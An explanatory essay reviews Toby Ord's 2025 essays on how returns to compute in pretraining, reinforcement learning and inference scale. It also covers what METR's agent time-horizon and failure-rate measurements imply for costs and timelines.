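# Toby Ord's 2025 essays on AI scaling and what they mean for timelines and risk

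## Ord's question, and what scaling laws say about pretraining

Toby Ord is a philosopher at Oxford University who studies risks to humanity's long-term future, the subject of his book *The Precipice*. He recounts in *Broad Timelines* that he and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members give part of their income to charity, in 2009. In 2025 he took up the narrower question of how much AI developers gain from each increase in compute, the amount of calculation they use to train or run a model.

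His answer is spread across a series of essays. The research organisation Forethought released the first, *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), on 13 January. *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* followed early in the year, and *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* in May. In the autumn Ord published *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* and *How Well Does RL Scale?* He had also published an essay on the hourly costs of AI agents by February 2026, when he answered readers in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) on an online forum.

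Developers can use extra compute in three places. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model tries tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to whether a grader marks its answers correct. Enough RL turns a base model into a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. Inference means running the finished model, and it takes more compute the more the model writes. Ord argues that costs rise steeply in all three.

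Charts of these gains usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. A straight line on such a chart looks like steady progress. Suppose a model scores 20% with $1 million of compute and gains 20 points per step. It reaches 40% at $10 million, 60% at $100 million and 80% at $1 billion. The first 20-point gain costs an extra $9 million and the last an extra $900 million.

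### The Scaling Paradox

The case for ever larger pretraining runs relied heavily on a 2020 OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each one's pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell along very smooth curves as they increased compute, data or the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who both became leaders in the industry's race to scale, have said that these curves led them to pursue scaling.

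Ord accepts the curves and objects to their slope. In the 2020 fit, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. *The Scaling Paradox* turns this round by defining accuracy as 1 divided by the loss, so that halving the loss counts as doubling the accuracy. Compute C then depends on accuracy a like this:

C = k × a^20, where k is a constant.

Doubling the accuracy takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times. The same conversion gives exponents of 11 for data and 13 for parameters, so doubling the accuracy takes roughly 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters. Accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so ten times the compute raises it by only about 12%. Few readers of the 2020 paper would have guessed this from its graphs, because both axes are logarithmic and the plotting software had stretched them so that every line ran from corner to corner. The slope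 is clear only from the numbers along the axes. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute increases a million-fold.

Computer scientists tend to call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a fixed power of the thing they want more of, and intractable if they grow exponentially. The 2020 law, with its 20th power, barely meets that definition of tractable. But the powers computer scientists see in practice rarely exceed 3, and Ord thinks hardly anyone would call a problem with a 20th power tractable.

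Training took about 4 × 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP) for GPT-2, 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so each model used around 70 times the compute of the one before. Under the 2020 scaling law, a 70-fold increase lowers the loss by about 19%. Users saw a clear improvement each time. Ord replies that in any other area of life people would expect a clear improvement from 70 times the resources, and would take the need for another 70-fold increase as a bad sign.

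In Ord's view, better algorithms lower the constant k but leave the exponent of 20 unchanged. He cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute had been growing fourfold a year, while algorithmic improvements cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together they make "effective compute" grow twelvefold a year. At that rate a million-fold increase takes about five and a half years, instead of the ten it would take at fourfold growth.

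Ord's own reconciliation is much the same. Progress per year has been impressive because the industry has multiplied its spending year after year, which he regards as a feat of logistics and counts as a cost. Progress per unit of compute is poor, but scaling may still be profitable because a model's commercial value can rise much faster than its accuracy. Sutskever and Amodei saw that compute could grow thousands of times beyond the largest existing experiment before a big company ran out of money, and that the reward might include automating more than half of all human labour. In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord also allows that scaling might get AI to the point where it can improve itself. He adds that humans learn without reading the whole internet, so a far more efficient method must exist, and whoever finds it will have enormous data centres to run it on.

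Ord later made the pessimistic case more bluntly on the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He said the industry had halved the error once by using a million times as much compute and could perhaps do so again, after which it is "probably" game over.

### What halving the loss would mean

The million-fold figure is calculated as if the loss could approach zero, but no model can predict text perfectly, because many sentences have several good continuations. A model that reads "My sister's name is", for example, can't predict the name with certainty. Some of the loss therefore comes from the language itself and would remain however good the model became.

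In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated how much. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually goes by the name of the model it introduced, Chinchilla. They fitted this formula to the losses of several hundred models:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible part. A developer can shrink the other two terms by making the model larger or training it on more text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and if a developer divides it between size and data in the best way, both terms shrink in inverse proportion to compute raised to the power 0.154 (0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62). Halving the reducible part then takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 90, times the compute. The exact number is uncertain. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI refitted the formula in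 2024 to data they had reconstructed from the paper's charts, and got exponents that imply about 50.

The gap between ninety and a million comes almost entirely from the choice of what to halve. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula puts its loss at about 1.94, of which only 0.25 is reducible. Ninety times the compute would bring the total down to roughly 1.81. That is only a 6% improvement in total loss, but it halves the reducible part. No amount of compute could halve the total, because most of it is irreducible.

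*The Scaling Paradox* points out that the Chinchilla paper's curve of loss against compute bends away from a straight line, and concludes that scaling is even worse than a power law. The curve does bend, but a minimum loss that can't be reduced is enough to cause this, while the rest of the loss still follows a power law. The bend is therefore weak evidence that models are running out of things to learn.

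Ord's qualitative point still holds after this correction, because halving the reducible loss three times would take 90 × 90 × 90, or about 730,000, times the compute. But the pace is faster. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, the reducible loss halves in a little under two years, while in Ord's version of the calculation the total loss takes five and a half years to halve.

Neither version measures useful work, which is what people want from a model. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy to predict, such as the end of a common word or a closing bracket. The few that depend on understanding an argument barely affect the average. Small differences in loss also add up over a long text. If the loss is in natural logarithms, a drop of 0.01 per token makes a 1,000-token passage about 22,000 times more probable under the model.

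A model's abilities can grow a lot while its loss falls only a little, as OpenAI's own numbers show. The German news site KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the log-perplexity of several base models on a sample of OpenAI's source code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a recent model whose arrival led to a series of solutions to long-open mathematical problems. On Ord's measure, accuracy rose by 30% from GPT-3.5 to the recent model. RL and longer reasoning also contributed to the new abilities, so the improved base model explains only part of them. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's chief scientist expects more field-changing abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68 but can't say what they will be.

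Capability can also improve without a lower pretraining loss. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), Ben Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from RL. So even if lowering the loss takes a huge increase in compute, making AI more capable may not. Ord himself allows that real-world effects may scale far better than the technical measures do. We therefore can't predict how fast AI will improve from the 2020 law alone.

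### Did pretraining stall?

The essays that followed *The Scaling Paradox* also rely on the claim that scaling up pretraining had stalled and that developers had turned to RL and inference to keep progress going. For most of 2025, outsiders could judge this only from rumours and the disappointing reception of some large models.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), to propose the measure as a shared basis for safety limits. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. Two days later Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until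 February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The ratio depends on the fitting method, and METR now puts it at between four and ten, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The record supports Ord for the period he was writing about, when pretraining at OpenAI had stalled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 differs little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3 and has been rapid since, so anyone who took the stall for a permanent limit would have been wrong within months of Ord's last essays.

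The size of the break is hard to explain with the old scaling law and ordinary growth in compute. Under a power law, if compute grows by the same factor every year, loss falls by less each year. For the slope to become seven times steeper on the same curve, the yearly growth factor of effective compute would have to rise to at least its seventh power. If effective compute for pretraining had been doubling each year during the stall, it would then have to grow at least 128-fold a year. If it had been growing twelvefold, in line with the figures Ord used, it would have to grow about 36 million-fold a year, which is absurd. Either OpenAI's starting pace was very low or something other than scale changed.

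A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw, thinks it was mostly the starting pace. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. METR's line bends at that point. GPT-6.2 came five or six months after Spud, which leaves time for a few overlapping increases in scale on computers OpenAI already had. If this account is right, the steep fall comes from OpenAI clearing a backlog and should level off. gw doesn't claim to know this is true, but calls it the null hypothesis and faults METR for leaving it out.

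Better algorithms are the obvious alternative and surely contributed, but public evidence suggests they improved more slowly than Ord assumed. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small models on every combination of yearly public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP each, and scored them on easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together that is a 44-fold reduction over six years, or just under twofold a year, compared with the threefold a year Ord took from Epoch AI. Experiments this small may mislead. Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, and that new designs helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, which a test at 10^19 FLOP can't measure.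 If they are right about designs, Ord's picture of algorithms as only reducing the compute needed for each level of performance is a little too simple.

Some of the speed-up may come from AI systems doing the research. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that improvements to training data are the kind of advance automated researchers could find by running many tests. This would matter most for Ord's argument, since he named self-improvement as one way to overcome poor returns. But Pachocki himself expects the burst of AI-driven advances in training methods to come later, possibly as early as 2027, so the 2026 data are weak evidence of self-improvement.

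Mowshowitz reports that Ord instead suspects the shape of the graph may be an artefact of measurement, and there are some grounds for this. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, with GPT-4o. If the new one makes longer tokens, each is harder to predict, and the loss per token goes up even when the model is no worse. Without a correction, this would hide real progress around 2024 and make the flat stretch look flatter. It would not explain a steep fall two years later unless the tokenizer changed again. OpenAI also concedes that the held-out sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact accounts for the pattern, and the tokenizer change, at least, seems too small to explain all of it.

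The best outside check came on 4 December, when Anthropic, whose chief science officer Jared Kaplan led the 2020 paper, published its own loss curve. According to METR's reading, as reported by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less distinct, partly because its loss had kept falling through the years when OpenAI's barely moved. The two companies use different test data, so their curves can't be compared directly. Even so, this favours the backlog explanation, because a general exhaustion of pretraining would have flattened both curves. Ord seems to have generalised from trouble that was worst at one company, though the milder speed-up at Anthropic means that better algorithms or AI assistance may also have contributed.

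The faster fall in loss has not sped up the rise in benchmark scores. METR finds no break at the matching date in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, or in its own equivalent. If loss drove capability directly, both should have started rising faster in early 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on RL at all, and that large-scale RL brought big gains on the Epoch index with almost no change in loss. Three METR researchers offered a related explanation on 5 December, in a note that they label as less thoroughly reviewed than METR's reports. They suggest that models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and that progress in this skill can raise scores even when the base model does not improve. On this view, OpenAI spent 2024 and 2025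 getting more out of much the same base models. When better base models later began to supply part of the gains, scores kept rising steadily, which hid the change.

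## What company benchmark charts show about inference and RL

In his next group of essays, Ord examines how well models turn extra output tokens into better answers. AI companies published little about this in 2024 and 2025 beyond the benchmark charts in their launch announcements, so Ord measured the slopes on those charts. These slopes are weaker evidence than the fitted curves he had for pretraining.

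### Ord's reading of the o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 with two charts of o1's score on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American high-school students. One plotted the score against RL compute and the other against inference compute, and in both the score rose along a nearly straight line. In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 21 January 2025), Ord pointed out that the compute axes were logarithmic, so the steady rise obscured an exponential increase in the compute required.

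He also asked whether o1 did better than brute force. *Large Language Monkeys* ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times on the same problem and kept the best answer. Their scores also rose in a nearly straight line from about 20% to 80%, so the shape of o1's line can't show that o1 does better than repeated guessing. Ord guessed that o1 was better, because otherwise OpenAI would not have needed so long to develop it, but he couldn't tell how much better because OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axes.

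The results for o3, the next model, came three months later. On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy, o1 had scored at most 32%, while o3 scored 76% on a low-compute setting and 88% on a high-compute one. Ord noticed that, compared with o1's low setting, o3 used more than ten times as much inference compute on its low setting and more than 1,000 times as much on its high setting. The high setting cost about $3,000 for a puzzle that an untrained person will solve for $3. Outsiders could not compare the two models directly, because no results showed them at the same cost and OpenAI had tuned only o3 on this benchmark. Ord thought o3 was probably somewhat more efficient, since its points seemed to lie on a higher line, but he called the data weak evidence.

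Ord estimated that the compute cost of a given result fell about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take five years. If so, OpenAI had given an early demonstration of what would be affordable around 2030. In a thread on 2 April 2025, he reported that the benchmark's organisers had raised their estimate for the low setting from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and presumed that the high setting had gone from $3,000 to $30,000. At his fourfold rate, this tenfold increase adds more than a year and a half to the wait, though Epoch AI's later estimates of falling prices would shorten it again.

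A LessWrong post, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, suggests that there may be thresholds, where a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. If so, the person who solves a puzzle for $3 is the wrong comparison, because there is no cheap human alternative for such research problems. AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems, so such thresholds seem to exist, although better base models also helped AI cross them.

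### Splitting the gain between RL and longer reasoning

By October 2025, Ord had data for a like-for-like comparison. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* uses Epoch AI's test results for two Anthropic models, Sonnet 3.6 and Sonnet 3.7. Sonnet 3.6 is the usual nickname for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet 3.7 was Anthropic's first reasoning model, and Ord assumed that Anthropic had built it by training Sonnet 3.6 further.

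Ord plotted each model's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis. Sonnet 3.7 appears several times, with different limits on thinking, and its points lie close to a straight line. Sonnet 3.6 has a single point at the low-token end, slightly below that line. The vertical gap between this point and the line is the improvement from RL when both models write the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement, up to Sonnet 3.7's best score, comes from writing more tokens.

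| Benchmark | Points from RL at equal length | Points from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (high-school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The 28-point gain on MATH level 5 took up to 30 times as many tokens, and the 15-point gain on GPQA Diamond took more than ten times as many. The AIME split is probably too lopsided, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the line must bend somewhere. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the part due to RL was still clearly smaller.

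Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already used the same two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and they split the gain about evenly. They measured it differently, by estimating how much more pretraining compute a model without reasoning would have needed to reach each score. Reasoning was worth roughly a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, with estimates between 1 and 100 times, and about half of the gain remained when they turned off Sonnet 3.7's extended thinking.

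But with extended thinking off, Sonnet 3.7 still writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Ho and Berg's method attributes the extra length to training, while Ord's attributes it to inference. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, doubling the tokens adds about 6 points and tripling them adds about 9. Counting those points as part of the RL gain would raise its share from 18% to between 34% and 44%, which is most of the way to an even split. Ord's method is better for measuring what RL adds at a given running cost.

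Ord's assumption about the base model has held up well. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the loss figures Kaplan published in December 2026, Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had nearly the same pretraining loss. Their scores on AECI, a capability index Anthropic uses, were 130, 133 and 140, so the jump to Sonnet 3.7 did not come from a better base model. But the three-point gain from 3.5 to 3.6 came before Anthropic had a reasoning model, so other late-stage training can also raise scores, and Ord's "RL" points may include some of its effect.

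The split doesn't show how Sonnet 3.6 would have done if allowed to write 30 times as much. A commenter under *How well does RL scale*, the LessWrong copy of Ord's next essay, argued that every model reaches a plateau where more thinking stops helping, and that the whole point of RL is to raise that plateau. Ord agreed that RL makes the longer reasoning productive. He was concerned with costs, because a company pays for RL once but pays for long reasoning every time someone uses the model. His figures are sound as a split of costs, but they understate RL's contribution to the gain, much of which needed both RL and longer reasoning.

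### From 10,000 times to a million

Ord's comparison covered only the first step from a base model to a reasoning model. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025), he went back to the o1 charts to ask what further RL would bring.

Over the hundredfold range of compute in each chart, more inference raises the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while more RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord took the RL slope to be half the inference slope. On that estimate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take twice as many orders of magnitude, or 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. In general, multiplying RL compute by R improves the score about as much as multiplying inference compute by √R, so ten times the RL compute has about the same effect as three times as many tokens at inference.

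Ord took a second reading from a chart from the launch of o3. It tracks o1 and then o3 through training, and the score rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold. Taken literally, his readings imply a factor of about 4,300 from the o1 chart and 7,400 from the o3 chart, so 10,000 is rounded up, but not by enough to change his point.

He also checked the rule against finished models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match it, as the rule predicts. The loss record has strengthened this check since 2025. oaoage gives a loss of about 0.904 for o1 and 0.902 for o3, so a better base model can't explain the difference. Ord's other check, from o3 to GPT-5, also shows a threefold saving in tokens, but it is close to circular. Nobody outside OpenAI knew how much RL GPT-5 had received, and Ord inferred a tenfold increase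 because that would fit the rule.

To compare RL with pretraining, Ord here treats each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 as a roughly 100-fold increase in pretraining compute. Two earlier studies, one by Andy Jones on board games and one by Epoch AI, had estimated that 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. By Ord's rule, matching 1,000 times the inference compute takes 1,000² times the RL compute, so a gain like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take 1,000,000 times the RL compute.

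This figure is much more sensitive to error than the 10,000, because any error in a slope changes an exponent. With the exact slopes Ord read off the o1 chart, the million becomes about 285,000. A commenter whom Ord addresses as Jacob guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's estimates imply three times as many. On Jacob's guess, a GPT-sized gain would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times the compute. If training compute grows fourfold each year, reaching that would take five to seven years instead of ten.

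### When RL stops being cheap

Ord argues that RL could drive the progress of 2024 and 2025 despite being so inefficient because companies had previously spent almost nothing on it. Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and RL costs 0.01, for a total of 1.01. Ten times as much RL raises the total to 1.1, an increase of about 9%. Getting the same benefit through inference would have tripled the cost of every answer.

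Once RL costs as much as pretraining, scaling it further raises the total cost of training much faster. If each costs 1 unit, the total is 2, and ten times as much RL raises it to 11, or 5.5 times the old total. After that, each tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by nearly ten. xAI's launch video for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was already spending as much on RL as on pretraining, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close. He estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold by then, while the total training cost had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing every chip in Grok 4's data centre with five new data centres of the same size.

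Even after parity, more RL can be worth the money for a model with many users. By Ord's rule, ten times the RL gives the same improvement as three times the tokens. Starting from parity, the RL adds 4.5 times the existing training bill, while the tokens add twice the existing inference bill. RL is therefore cheaper if the company will spend more than 2.25 times as much on running the model as it spent on training it. Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running models than on training them, so some may well be past that point. The next tenfold increase in RL would be worthwhile only for a company with an inference bill ten times larger, so Ord's limit still applies, but probably about one tenfold increase later than parity.

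Ord has softened his conclusion. The October essay ended by suggesting that "we may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, but he conceded on LessWrong that this came across more strongly than he intended. In the November version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he changed the wording to "may be losing". He had also expected one more jump from cheap RL after GPT-5, and he now allowed for "another jump or two".

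### Does RL teach too little?

A month before making these estimates, Ord proposed a reason RL might be inefficient. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information a model gets from pretraining and from RL. In pretraining, the model is given the right answer for every token. Picking one token out of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, and a model that already predicts well still gains perhaps 3 bits from each. In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a grade, which gives it at most one bit. It gets the full bit only if it succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result carries less information.

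Reasoning models at the time wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt at a hard mathematics problem, and Ord guessed that long software tasks took about a million. He concluded that RL provides between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training, and that the gap will widen as companies train on longer tasks.

Bits are a poor measure of what a model learns. In Ord's illustrative figures, RL for o3 took about a tenth as much compute as pretraining and provided less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute. RL would then account for less than a hundred-thousandth of the information in o3's training, yet it helped make o3 far more capable than GPT-4o, which had the same pretraining loss. A bit about whether a proof worked must be worth far more than a bit about the wording of a web page. Ord makes much the same point and adds that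 graders could pass on more than one bit by giving partial credit.

Jacob found a separate problem with using this theory to explain the charts. If RL always needed 10,000 times the compute of pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic axis would move to the right but keep the same slope. Ord had measured a difference in slope, and he accepted the objection. The curve flattens only if the information gained per unit of compute keeps shrinking during training. Longer attempts could cause this. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average attempt grew steadily from 500 to about 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training rounds, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times the rounds. That would halve the slope. This growth in length explains part of the effect Ord measured, and companies could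 reduce it by keeping attempts short.

Ord also predicted in the essay that RL would make models very good at what companies train them on but bring fewer of the unplanned abilities that came with GPT-3 and GPT-4. Ho and Berg's results go somewhat against this. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks they checked showed essentially no gain from reasoning, and most of the others improved by more than five points. But a photo-location test and a creative-writing test were among those that barely improved, and most benchmarks use tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is where RL works best.

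### How well the estimates hold up

Epoch AI replied to Ord in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, which accepts much of his argument. Epoch AI agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, extra inference often seems to use compute more efficiently than extra RL. It suspects that Ord even understates the benefits of inference, since he mostly leaves out methods such as running a model many times in parallel. It also agrees that RL lets models do new tasks largely by making longer outputs useful.

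It objects to the 10,000 figure because Ord read his slopes off a handful of points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis, for models whose training outsiders know little about. The complaint about the axis is partly out of date, because the November version of Ord's essay includes a copy of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirm the hundredfold range. The complaint about the shortage of data is fair, since all of his RL curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

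Epoch AI also doubts that the slope is fixed. It cites a study of RL scaling in which performance on comparable benchmarks rose more than twice as steeply with a newer training method as with GRPO, a standard one. Because the slope is in the exponent, doubling it would cut Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference, and his factor of a million to 1,000. The experiments show that the slope depends on the method, but they used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they can't show that OpenAI achieved anything similar. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL while it was such a small part of the cost, so its early charts are a poor guide to how well RL can scale.

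The loss figures from December 2026 allow a rough test on finished models. They include GPT-4o (127 points) and o3 (149), which Lorica compared, and two more informative models in between. oaoage lists o1 at 142.5 and GPT-4.5 at 137. Ord estimates that pretraining compute rose about tenfold for GPT-4.5, which scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and scored 6.5 points higher. A tenfold increase in pretraining therefore gained about 1.5 times as many points as a tenfold increase in RL, which is at the low end of Jacob's guess and only half the gap that Ord estimated. The tenfold increase in RL also cost far less.

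There are two reasons to treat this with caution. Ord's tenfold figure is relative to GPT-4, and OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4o took. The scores also include whatever o3 gained by thinking for longer, so RL at a fixed length may have added less than 6.5 points. For the same reason, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows the combined gain from RL and inference, but not how much came from each. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the recent rise of Epoch's own index at about 15 points a year. If the two indexes use similar scales, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier, without a better base model.

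In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale RL caused both changes. If he is right, the faster pace has lasted about two years at OpenAI, longer than one would expect if the RL gains that require little compute had run out soon after GPT-5. But OpenAI's base models started improving again in early 2026, at about the time Ord expected RL gains to fade, so those improvements may have masked the slowdown Ord predicted.

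## What AI agents cost, from measured task lengths and prices

Ord based his estimates for RL on charts published by the company selling the models. For AI agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, he had independent data from METR. METR had tested agents from several companies on the same tasks, timed people doing those tasks, and estimated the cost of using the agents and the people.

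### How METR measures time horizons

METR hires skilled professionals to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. METR then runs each agent six times on every task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

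The horizon measures how hard a task is, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these people to new hires or freelancers, because they start without background knowledge. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

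*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025), which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ord was working with horizons of around two hours. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

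Measurements of time horizons have become less certain as the horizons have grown longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those tasks would take a person. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more. It later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still reports that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

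Horizon estimates also depend on the analysis. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The pace of improvement is therefore much better established than any single horizon. Ord divides by the horizon to estimate costs, so errors in the horizon carry over into his estimates.

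### From a half-life to a falling failure rate

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (May 2025), Ord proposed a simple explanation for why success falls with task length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive element, and its 50% horizon h is its half-life. On a task of length t:

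chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling a task's length squares the agent's chance of success. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. For a 99% chance of success, the task length t can be at most 0.0145 × h, or about 1/70 of the agent's 50% horizon h.

METR's first paper already contained a hint that this was too generous for short tasks. The formula puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR had measured about a fifth. In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, the standard next step in survival analysis. It adds one number, k, to the formula:

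chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's half-life. If k is below 1, the failure rate per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (4 February 2026), Ord accepted the correction and took 0.6 as typical of agents. Two workers with the same 50% horizon can then differ a great deal on other tasks:

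| Task length, compared with the 50% horizon | Success with a constant failure rate (k = 1) | Typical agent (k = 0.6) | Human (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The correction raises agents' estimated success rates on long tasks and lowers them on short ones. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to about 1/1,160. Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours, would be 99% reliable on tasks of about 15 seconds, compared with about four minutes under the half-life model.

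Hamilton found no sign that k improves with larger models. Progress came from a lower failure rate at every point in the task. If that continues, the 99% horizon will grow as fast as the 50% horizon but reach any given length about ten doublings later, compared with six under the half-life model. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about three years instead of less than two.

These delays are very uncertain because a small change in k changes them greatly. At k = 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the 99% horizon would be 1/110 of the 50% horizon. The curve also can't be trusted at the extremes, even if it fits well in the middle. With the human value of k, someone with an eight-hour 50% horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting a third of a second, which is absurd.

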